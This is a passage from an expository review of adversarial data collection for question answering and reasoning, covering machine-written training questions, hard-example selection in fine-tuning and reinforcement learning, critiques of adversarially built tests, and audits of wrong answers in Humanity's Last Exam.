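The machine-written questions also improved results on 9 of the 12 MRQA datasets. The largest gain was on the quiz questions in SearchQA, where the larger set raised F1 from 25.5 to 34.3. On TriviaQA, the larger set lowered F1 from 70.8 to 65.5.

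On Natural Questions, almost all the benefit came from the human-written questions. Adding AdversarialQA to SQuAD raised F1 from 58.5 to 68.7, and adding machine-written questions as well raised it only to 68.8. In *Beat the AI*, training only on the questions written against RoBERTa slightly lowered the score on Natural Questions. Mixing adversarial with ordinary data therefore seems to prevent that loss too, although the mixture also had 30,000 more questions than SQuAD alone.

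### How much still depends on people

The team also trained RoBERTa on machine-written questions alone. After training on 381,000 of them, it scored 58.7 on the questions that BERT had answered incorrectly, compared with 43.5 after training on SQuAD and 65.3 after training on SQuAD and AdversarialQA. On each of the three parts of AdversarialQA, the gain over SQuAD training from machine-written questions was 70% to 72% as large as the gain from adding people's adversarial questions.

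But BART had learned from those human-written questions. In an earlier comparison without filtering, the team trained one version of BART only on SQuAD questions and another on both SQuAD and adversarial questions. A question-answering model trained on the first version's output scored 32.3 on the questions BERT had answered incorrectly, and one trained on the second version's output scored 44.1. The generator got much more use out of the human adversarial data but didn't replace it.

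The filtering step is almost the opposite of adversarial collection because, without people to check the questions, a generated question is most trustworthy when existing models agree on its answer.

Even so, such questions were useful for training. The strictest version of the filter kept only those that all six models answered as intended. A new model trained on the 250,000 questions that passed scored 54.6 on the questions that BERT had got wrong, 11 points more than a model trained on SQuAD. Part of the gain may come from having almost three times as many questions, or from the new model learning abilities the six already had.

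### Giving writers a generator

A generator can also help human adversaries instead of replacing them. Bartolo and colleagues tried this in *Models in the Loop*. Their comparison without a generator agreed with Kaushik and colleagues' randomized study on adversarial tests but not on out-of-domain tests. With a generator, the writer highlighted an answer and the generator could suggest a question. In some settings, it could also suggest the answer. In most settings, writers asked for fewer than one suggestion per question.

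The table compares three of the settings in which writers tried to fool the model. In the last two, a generator trained on AdversarialQA offered writers the suggestions it rated most likely.

| Help for the writer | Median time per question | Fooled the model | Median time per confirmed success | F1 on questions that beat BERT | MRQA average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 s | 1.86% | 81 min | 34.2 | 58.8 |
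| Suggested questions | 54.2 s | 3.09% | 41 min | 36.9 | 56.8 |
| Suggested questions and answers | 38.5 s | 5.63% | 16 min | 40.3 | 55.9 |

Suggestions from a text generator made adversarial writing much faster, and models trained on the resulting data did better on AdversarialQA. However, they did worse out of domain in all fifteen settings where adversarial writers had a generator. One likely reason is that the suggestions resembled the questions the generator had learned from, which would help on AdversarialQA but make the data less varied and so less useful for other datasets.

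The disadvantage mostly disappeared when the team added 2,000 SQuAD questions to each training set. Models trained on the unassisted writers' data then averaged 60.1 on MRQA, and those trained on data from the assisted settings averaged between 57.5 and 61.0. Each setting produced only one dataset, so the unassisted writers' lead may also be partly luck.

Suggestions were a poor substitute for an adversary. They raised ordinary writers' MRQA average by at most 2.3 points, while trying to fool a model raised it by 6.8.

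### Do current models learn more from examples they find hard?

Work from 2025 and 2026 revisits the idea behind filtering with much larger models. These studies usually start from an existing pool of examples and compare the hard ones with an equal number chosen at random. None of the studies below uses examples that people wrote to fool the model, so they are evidence about selecting examples a model fails on, not about writing new ones to fool it.

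Random selection is hard to beat in ordinary fine-tuning, where the model sees the right answer. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) trained Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on between 1% and 75% of three multiple-choice datasets. They chose examples either at random or by ranking them on five measures of difficulty, such as how little confidence a model had in the right answer. Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best.

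The team suspected that the hard examples were too similar. They sorted each dataset into clusters of similar examples and measured how much each selection's mix of clusters differed from the full dataset's. Accuracy fell as this difference grew, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Random selections always matched the full dataset most closely. Picking one random example from each cluster worked about as well as random selection or slightly better. Once a selection covered every cluster, choosing the hardest example from each instead of a random one brought no further gain.

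They also tested OLMo 2 on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a varied collection of instructions and answers. Training on a quarter of these, chosen for difficulty, gave scores of 29.5% to 32.3% on HumanEval, a programming test, depending on how difficulty was measured. A random quarter gave 37.5%, and a quarter chosen by the cluster method gave 40.2%. But on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, the differences were mostly small, and some selections of hard examples beat random ones.

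Hard examples can also be a poor choice when a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) used only half of the pairs, chosen to suit the model's ability, and got better results than all the methods it compared against. Larger models could make use of harder pairs. Label noise doesn't seem to explain the problem with hard pairs, since reversing the preferences in the hardest 40% helped only marginally.

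### Why a problem the model never solves teaches it little

In GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem without seeing a worked answer, and a program rewards the correct ones. Since the model learns by comparing its attempts, a problem provides no signal if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds.

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds and *G* the number of attempts. The chance of getting a mixture of successes and failures is

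1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*.

With eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99% for a problem that the model solves half the time, but under 8% for one it solves 1% of the time. With 64 attempts, the chance for the harder problem rises to 47%. *CoScale-RL* (2026) uses this calculation to argue for making more attempts at hard problems. But more attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried several remedies that give credit for partial progress, and none enabled its model to solve a task on which it initially had no successes.

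Such problems are common. For Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that 44% give no signal with eight attempts per problem, and 17% still give none with 64. These figures include problems that the model always solves.

Hard problems can still be the most useful if the model sometimes solves them. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) trained three models on different tenths of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained on the test.

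| Model | Easiest tenth | Medium tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |

Training on the hardest problems beats training on random ones by 1 to 5 points, a much smaller gap than the one between hard and easy problems. For Qwen3-4B, 34% of training steps on the hardest tenth had both successes and failures, compared with 19% on the random tenth and 4% on the easiest. The model could therefore still solve some of the hardest tenth of a set of school problems.

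Pikus and colleagues also claim that training on hard problems improves out-of-domain performance, but the evidence is very weak. They tested the models on 15 competition questions, with eight attempts at each. The model trained on hard problems solved six, while the original model and the one trained on random problems each solved five.

Other studies find that the hardest problems are the least useful. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) grouped mathematics training problems by how often a model solved them in eight attempts. Medium-difficulty problems helped most, and problems it never solved helped least. Leaving out the hardest group gave better results than training on everything.

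Training on some hard problems made the model worse, because it was rewarded for lucky answers. For one geometry problem, it wrote only the correct answer, 40, with no reasoning. A rare success on a very hard problem is more likely to be luck, just as an apparent failure by a very good model is more likely to be the writer's mistake.

Results in programming are similar. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 3,036 easy, medium or hard questions. Training on hard questions was slow and led to worse scores on a programming benchmark, although the model remained competitive on mathematics. On the benchmark's medium and hard problems, training on medium questions led to better scores than training on easy or hard ones.

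### What this means for keeping only failures

A model's failures are useful training examples when the answers are reliable and the model is close to getting them right. In the most favorable case, Pikus and colleagues started with 1,000 GSM8K problems and trained each of three models only on the 343 to 409 it had solved less than a quarter of the time. These models scored 84% to 92% on the test, compared with 77% to 85% after training on all 1,000. But the models must have solved most of these hard problems occasionally, because GRPO, the training method, can't learn from problems a model never solves.

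Human-written adversarial examples come with answers, so a model can learn even from those it would never get right by itself. But they don't avoid the loss of coverage that Pandia and colleagues found. Keeping only the examples a model fails makes that loss worse, because it discards whole kinds of examples that the model already handles.

Training only on hard examples can also make a model worse at easy ones. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), a model trained only on hard mathematics problems steadily got better at problems it had been unable to solve, but gradually lost the ability to solve easy ones. In *Beat the AI*, adding ordinary questions to the training data fixed a similar loss.

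The right difficulty for examples also changes during training. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) repeatedly measured which GSM8K problems were hard for their model. Staying with medium problems gave 64.5% accuracy, moving to somewhat harder ones gave 65.9%, and going further gave 64.1%. The differences are small, but they suggest that harder examples help only up to a point.

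Whether an example counts as a failure depends on the model and how much it can write. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) sorted 15,470 problems by whether a model never, sometimes or always solved them. Switching to another model moved 32% of them to a different group. For one model, raising the limit on response length from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens (word pieces) cut the share of hard problems from 33% to 11%. A dataset that keeps only one model's failures therefore discards examples that another model, or the same model with a higher length limit, could learn from.

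## Do adversarially collected tests measure models fairly?

A test made only of questions that one model got wrong is unfair to that model and others like it, and a low score on it doesn't show that a model is bad at the task. Such tests can still separate strong models from weak ones. But as models improve, wrong reference answers account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes, which has been a serious problem for Humanity's Last Exam.

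### Different errors instead of fewer

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting examples that current models get wrong is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test.

One of their objections is that a reading comprehension test should cover everything the task involves, and a test made of one model's failures may not. If the adversary model has mastered questions about dates, the test will contain hardly any, and a new model that is terrible with dates will lose almost no points. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, for example, "when" questions nearly disappeared from the set that fooled BERT.

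The other objection is that a model can do well on such a test by making different errors from the model used to collect it, rather than fewer errors. Suppose model A gets 100 of 1,000 ordinary questions wrong, and those 100 become the test.

| Model | Errors on all 1,000 | Errors on A's 100 failures | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 90% | 0% |
| B | 100, unrelated to A's | 10 | 90% | 90% |
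| C | 50, all shared with A | 50 | 95% | 50% |

C makes only half of A's errors and no new ones, so it is the better model. But B, which is no more accurate than A, beats C by 40 points. Bowman and Dahl point out that developers could exploit this, for example by avoiding the adversary's pretraining data so that their model's mistakes overlap less with the adversary's. Real models share many more errors than A and B do, so the effect is probably smaller in practice.

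Bowman and Dahl also give a good reason for wanting harder tests. Raising accuracy from 80% to 81% removes 5% of a model's errors, and a few thousand examples are enough to detect the change. Raising it from 98% to 98.1% also removes 5% of the errors, but detecting that takes about a hundred times as much data. They estimate that a dataset of 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million.

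Questions that every model gets right don't help to compare models, so little is lost by dropping them. Adversarial selection, however, drops the questions that one particular model gets right, and other models may well get those wrong. Bowman and Dahl would rather keep ordinary collection and improve it, for instance by having experts add examples where coverage is thin.

### Why a low score doesn't measure ability

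Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warns against misreading low scores on these tests. If a model makes any errors, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. The same is true of people. Even a careful, well-qualified person will sometimes disagree with the majority about an ambiguous example. That person would score 0% on a test built from those disagreements, but the score wouldn't mean that they can't read.

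Bowman therefore calls absolute scores on these tests meaningless as measures of what a model can do. Bowman sees the tests' usefulness for comparing models as a largely separate question.

Bowman found two papers that make this mistake. One cites the Adversarial NLI results as evidence that language models ignore negation, and the other cites them to show that numerical reasoning is hard for models. Neither mentions that writers had been trying to fool the models. Bowman suggests that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether somebody designed the test to trick it or a similar model.

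### Attacking each model separately

Bowman and Dahl quote Dynabench's documentation and agree that ordinary benchmarks saturate, contain artifacts, encourage overfitting and can be deceiving, but they reject adversarial data collection as the remedy. Dynabench's creators had anticipated part of this criticism. Their proposals to use several adversaries and mix in ordinary data would restore some of the coverage that adversarial collection loses.

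Dynabench's main measure, the rate of confirmed errors, is a better reply because it also counts the examples that the model gets right. Writers also look for each new model's own weaknesses, so a model gains nothing by making different errors from the last one. In the example above, writers would have as many errors to find in model B as in model A.

Bowman and Dahl suggest a very similar approach, with occasional competitions that compare how hard it is to fool each of several systems, alongside frequent tests on ordinary data. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about fixed test sets made of examples that an old model got wrong.

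Bartolo and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind in their study of machine-written questions. They assigned writers to the four models at random, so the rates at which people fooled each model are comparable. Rates from different studies, or from different rounds of one study, usually aren't comparable, because writers improve with practice and the rules can change, as they did between rounds of Adversarial NLI.

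This kind of comparison takes more work than a fixed test, which can be rerun as is on a new model. People have to write new examples each time, preferably with the older models included again for reference.

### Eighteen models and four filtered tests

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied how the choice of adversary affects a test's results. They mainly used adversarial filtering, which is practical to repeat with many adversaries. They took test examples from SNLI, MNLI and two multiple-choice datasets about common sense, Cosmos QA and Social IQa. They filtered each set separately with each of 18 pretrained models, then measured how well the same 18 types of model did on every version.

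The filter was a version of AFLite that trained its classifiers only on the training data. It removed any test example that these classifiers easily classified correctly. In most cases, the first pass removed more than half of the examples.

The filtered tests were harder for almost all the models, and stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. No model scored above 45% on the version filtered with the strongest adversary, a large DeBERTa model, where guessing would score about 33%. Scores on the two commonsense datasets fell less, and most models stayed well above guessing.

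Filtering SNLI and MNLI with a strong adversary greatly changed how models ranked. On the commonsense datasets, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order depended on the adversary.

Some of this instability is probably noise. With the strongest filters, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on SNLI and MNLI. If a filtered test has 1,000 questions, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so many models with similar scores could switch ranks by chance. Phang and colleagues note that a stronger adversary leaves more questions on which every model is close to guessing. The ranking may therefore be unstable because the test no longer measures much, even if it doesn't favor any particular model.

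The results for models tested against their own filters are better evidence of unfairness. When the filter used the same pretrained model, nearly every model dropped several places in the ranking and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom. The team trained the filtering copy separately from the tested copy and on far less data, so the disadvantage extends beyond the exact copy used for filtering. This fits the retraining test in *Beat the AI*, where new copies of a model still failed most of the questions that the original had failed.

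Filtering also selected examples that people disagreed about. Five people had labeled each SNLI and MNLI test example, and at least three had to agree for it to enter the dataset. The examples the filter removed first had consistently high agreement, while agreement among those it kept fell as the adversary got stronger. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled.

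Bowman and Dahl cite an estimate that 20% of the examples in several inference datasets are significantly ambiguous, so a filter can find plenty of them. If a test consists mostly of these examples, a model's rank depends on how well it guesses the majority label when people disagreed. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such examples and asking models to predict how people's answers are split. They also consider filtering with several adversaries at once, which might reduce the penalty for any one model but wouldn't help with the disagreement, since it appeared with every adversary.

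The team then tested models trained on SNLI and MNLI on the human-written examples in Adversarial NLI. In the first round, about half the models did no better than chance, while the stronger ones scored well above it. In the second and third rounds, most models scored at chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. The tests for those two rounds are made up of examples that RoBERTa got wrong, and RoBERTa scored markedly below chance on them.

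Most of the models in the study were weaker than RoBERTa on ordinary inference data, yet many of them outscored it here. Bowman and Dahl had predicted this distortion. The weaker models made different errors from RoBERTa, but not fewer in general.

The questions from *Beat the AI* gave a more useful ranking. Almost every model scored above 20% F1 on them, and stronger models still did relatively better. Phang and colleagues are cautious about the human-written tests because only two of the models they studied had been used as adversaries to collect them. They advise testing a wide range of models and not judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model it was collected against.

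### How wrong answers pile up

The writers' mistakes that collect among a model's apparent failures also damage tests, where they make a correct answer count as an error.

Suppose writers produce 1,000 questions, and 20 of them (2%) have a wrong reference answer. A model answers 90% of the other 980 correctly, so it misses 98. If its answers never match the wrong reference answers, it is also marked wrong on those 20. A test made of the questions it was marked wrong on then has 118 questions, and 17% of them have wrong reference answers. If the model instead answers 99% of the 980 correctly, it misses only about 10. The test then has about 30 questions, and 67% of them have wrong reference answers.

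Independent checkers reduce the problem. The table shows the share of wrong answers left in the test, assuming the checkers never reject a sound question.

| Model's accuracy on sound questions | No checking | Checkers catch half of the wrong answers | Checkers catch nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 17% | 9% | 2% |
| 99% | 67% | 51% | 17% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 91% | 67% |

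A check that catches nine in ten wrong answers offsets one tenfold fall in the model's error rate. If the error rate falls tenfold again, the checkers have to catch 99 in 100. In practice, checkers also reject some sound but difficult questions. If they rejected a fifth of those, the 17% in the third row would rise to 20%.

The calculation assumes that the model is always marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong. The model might instead match that answer, by making the same mistake as the writer or by luck. If it did so on one in five of these questions, the unchecked shares would only fall from 17% to 14% and from 67% to 62%.

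A perfect model would score 33% on a test where 67% of the reference answers are wrong. It could score higher only by repeating the writers' mistakes, so a worse model could outscore it.

Ordinary tests develop the same problem once models have solved most of the sound questions. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) describe a case from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models frequently failed had automatic checks that rejected correct solutions. A test made of a strong model's failures can have this problem from the start, while an ordinary test may take years to develop it.

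### How Humanity's Last Exam selected its questions

The most prominent recent test of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in more than a hundred subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in a paper of the same name. The organizers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI (2026), describe how the test was made in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

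Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, which were first tested on several leading models. Exact-answer questions advanced only if the models failed to solve them, and multiple-choice questions only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Expert reviewers and the organizers then narrowed these to about 6,000 candidates, from which they chose the 2,500 public questions and a separate private set.

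Contributors had strong incentives to write questions the models would get wrong. The best 50 questions won $5,000 each and the next 500 won $500 each, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

The first published scores were very low. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, and OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, scored 8.0%. The organizers acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design" and warn against reading much into small changes near zero. Models can get some of the selected questions right on another attempt because their answers vary.

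But the exam is also hard for models that weren't used to select its questions. Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out after the questions were public, scored only 7.8%. Two other later models did much better, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 21.6% and GPT-5 scoring 25.3%.

The organizers' figures also allow a rough estimate of how many reference answers were wrong before expert review. About 19% of the attempts produced a question that stumped the models. If 5% of all attempts had a wrong reference answer and the models never matched one, 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or 27%, would have had wrong answers. So even fairly careful writers could have sent the reviewers a pool in which more than a quarter of the answers were wrong, although this estimate ignores repeated attempts at the same question.

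The review process for Humanity's Last Exam was probably too light to remove most of the wrong answers. In the first round, one to three people with graduate degrees read each question, mainly to help the contributor improve it. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. The checkers in *Beat the AI* answered the questions themselves, which takes seconds for a Wikipedia passage but could take hours for a research-level chemistry problem.

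### The audits

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Using AI-assisted analysis and human review, it found that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of them (±3.7 points). FutureHouse blamed an exam-building process that emphasized questions models couldn't answer. It also released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

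About a month after announcing the exam, Scale AI had already offered rewards to people who reported major mistakes in the questions or answers. After the audit, Phan and colleagues revised their paper and reported that their own check had found problems in 18% of a health-focused subset. Under conditions closer to FutureHouse's, the rate rose to 25%. The two estimates are therefore closer than they look, and much of the difference comes from how much disagreement is needed to count an answer as wrong.

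Chemistry, biology and medicine make up only 18% of the exam, but *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation, and several leading models each tried to solve it eight times. A second group of experts then made the final decision. If something was wrong but fixable, two teams independently proposed corrections, and the experts chose between them or combined them.

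Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The team corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain, often because the reviewers lacked the specialist knowledge to judge them. The number of corrections overstates the effect on models' scores, because some questions had errors only in the explanation, which isn't scored.

One corrected question is about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question is what share of the draft the second model should accept if both are the same model. The original answer was less than 100%, because different hardware routines give slightly different results. The corrected answer is exactly 100%, as the theory implies. An engineer might defend the original answer, so the question was at least ambiguous.

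The table shows the percentage of text-only questions that seven models answered correctly before and after the corrections. The last two columns cover only questions where the team had changed the question or the answer.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
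| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Dividing each model's gain on the whole exam by its gain on the changed questions gives an estimate of the share of questions the team changed. For most models, the estimate is about 26% of the text-only exam. This is close to FutureHouse's figure for chemistry and biology, although some changes only fixed notation or formatting.

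After the corrections, every model did better on the changed questions than on the exam as a whole, as we would expect from the label-error arithmetic. A question with a correct answer key got into the exam only if it was difficult, but one with a wrong key could get in even if it was easy, because the models' correct answers counted as failures.

However, the corrections may favor models somewhat. Zhai and colleagues used models to help find errors and suggest fixes, so they may have been more likely to notice a mistake when the models had the right answer. They also work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained about as much as its competitors, so there is no sign that the corrections favored it over them.

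The wrong answers made every model look worse and exaggerated some differences between models, but they didn't change the models' order on the whole exam. After the corrections, Gemini's lead over DeepSeek shrank from 15.5 points to 11.8 on the whole exam, and from 11.1 to 1.5 on the changed questions. Gemini had matched more of the original answers, perhaps because it was better at guessing what a badly written question meant, or because it had seen some of the public answers in training.

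The errors also made models look more overconfident than they were. The organizers had reported that models often gave wrong answers with high confidence. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28% on the changed questions but only from 45% to 36% on the whole exam, which means much of the overconfidence was real.

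### Comparing models with people

Test designers can guard against broken questions by measuring how well people answer them. Sung and colleagues' AdvScore measures how adversarial a set of questions is by comparing the questions' difficulty for people and for models. People and models are both marked wrong on a question whose reference answer is wrong, so such a question shouldn't raise a test's AdvScore.

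Sung and colleagues compared two trivia sets and found that people's lead over the models was smaller on the older one. A shrinking lead is a useful warning that a test is becoming less adversarial. The lead is also easier to interpret than a model's score alone, because it accounts for questions that people also get wrong.

This approach works less well for Humanity's Last Exam, because its questions typically require graduate-level expertise and few people could answer more than a small part of it. Researchers could compare models with specialists in each subject, but this would be expensive. And if models become better than people at a task, people won't outscore them even on sound questions, although those questions may still separate better models from worse ones.

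### Do adversarial tests last longer?

A common argument for adversarial tests is that they stay useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues studied how 60 text benchmarks wear out. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score that seems achievable. Their index is

*S* = exp(−*R*²),

where *R* is the gap between the first and fifth best scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. If the top five are tied, *S* is 1. As the gap grows, *S* approaches 0.

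On this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (at least 0.7). Humanity's Last Exam scored 0.22. Its top five models were 11.4 points apart, which is 1.23 times the estimated uncertainty.

That estimate is conservative because Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of 2,500 questions as if it had only 50, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results. With the usual formula, the gap would be almost nine times the uncertainty, so the exam separated the leading models much more clearly than its index suggests. But the exam was also fairly new, so its low saturation doesn't show that selecting questions against models made it last longer.

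Akhtar and colleagues suggest that expert and adversarial design may help a benchmark resist saturation, but none of the six hypotheses they tested was about adversarial design. Their sample includes Adversarial NLI, DROP and the adversarially filtered tests HellaSwag and WinoGrande, but they didn't compare these as a group with the other benchmarks.

The strongest patterns in their data were that older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so, though the trend with age alone was weak. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks had private questions.

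Regular updates, which are central to the case for dynamic benchmarks, don't guarantee that a benchmark will keep separating models either. LiveBench replaces questions over time to keep models from memorizing them, yet it had an index of 0.99. Its top five models scored within about one point of each other, at around 79%, so it had almost stopped separating them well before they solved it. LiveBench isn't adversarial, though, and questions written to fool the latest models might have separated them better.

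Adversarial tests start with more room for improvement, but models can improve on them quickly. Bowman gives figures for Jia and Liang's distracting sentences. On the harder version of that test, the best model from 2017 scored 39% F1 and XLNet, a model from 2019, scored 69%, which removed about half of the errors. Over the same period, scores on ordinary SQuAD questions rose from 81% to 89%, removing about 42% of the errors. Models therefore removed a similar share of the errors on both tests, though the adversarial test started with many more.

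Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose quickly too. The best model in the organizers' first results scored 8.5%. About a year later, Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4% on the original text-only questions, and stronger models have come out since.

Wrong answers shorten the useful life of such a test. If 18% of the answers are wrong, a model that gets every question right will score only 82%. As the best models approach that limit, the differences between their scores depend more and more on which models match the wrong answers. Correcting the answers can keep a test useful for longer without adding new questions, though the 689 uncertain questions in *HLE-Verified* show how hard it can be to correct every answer.
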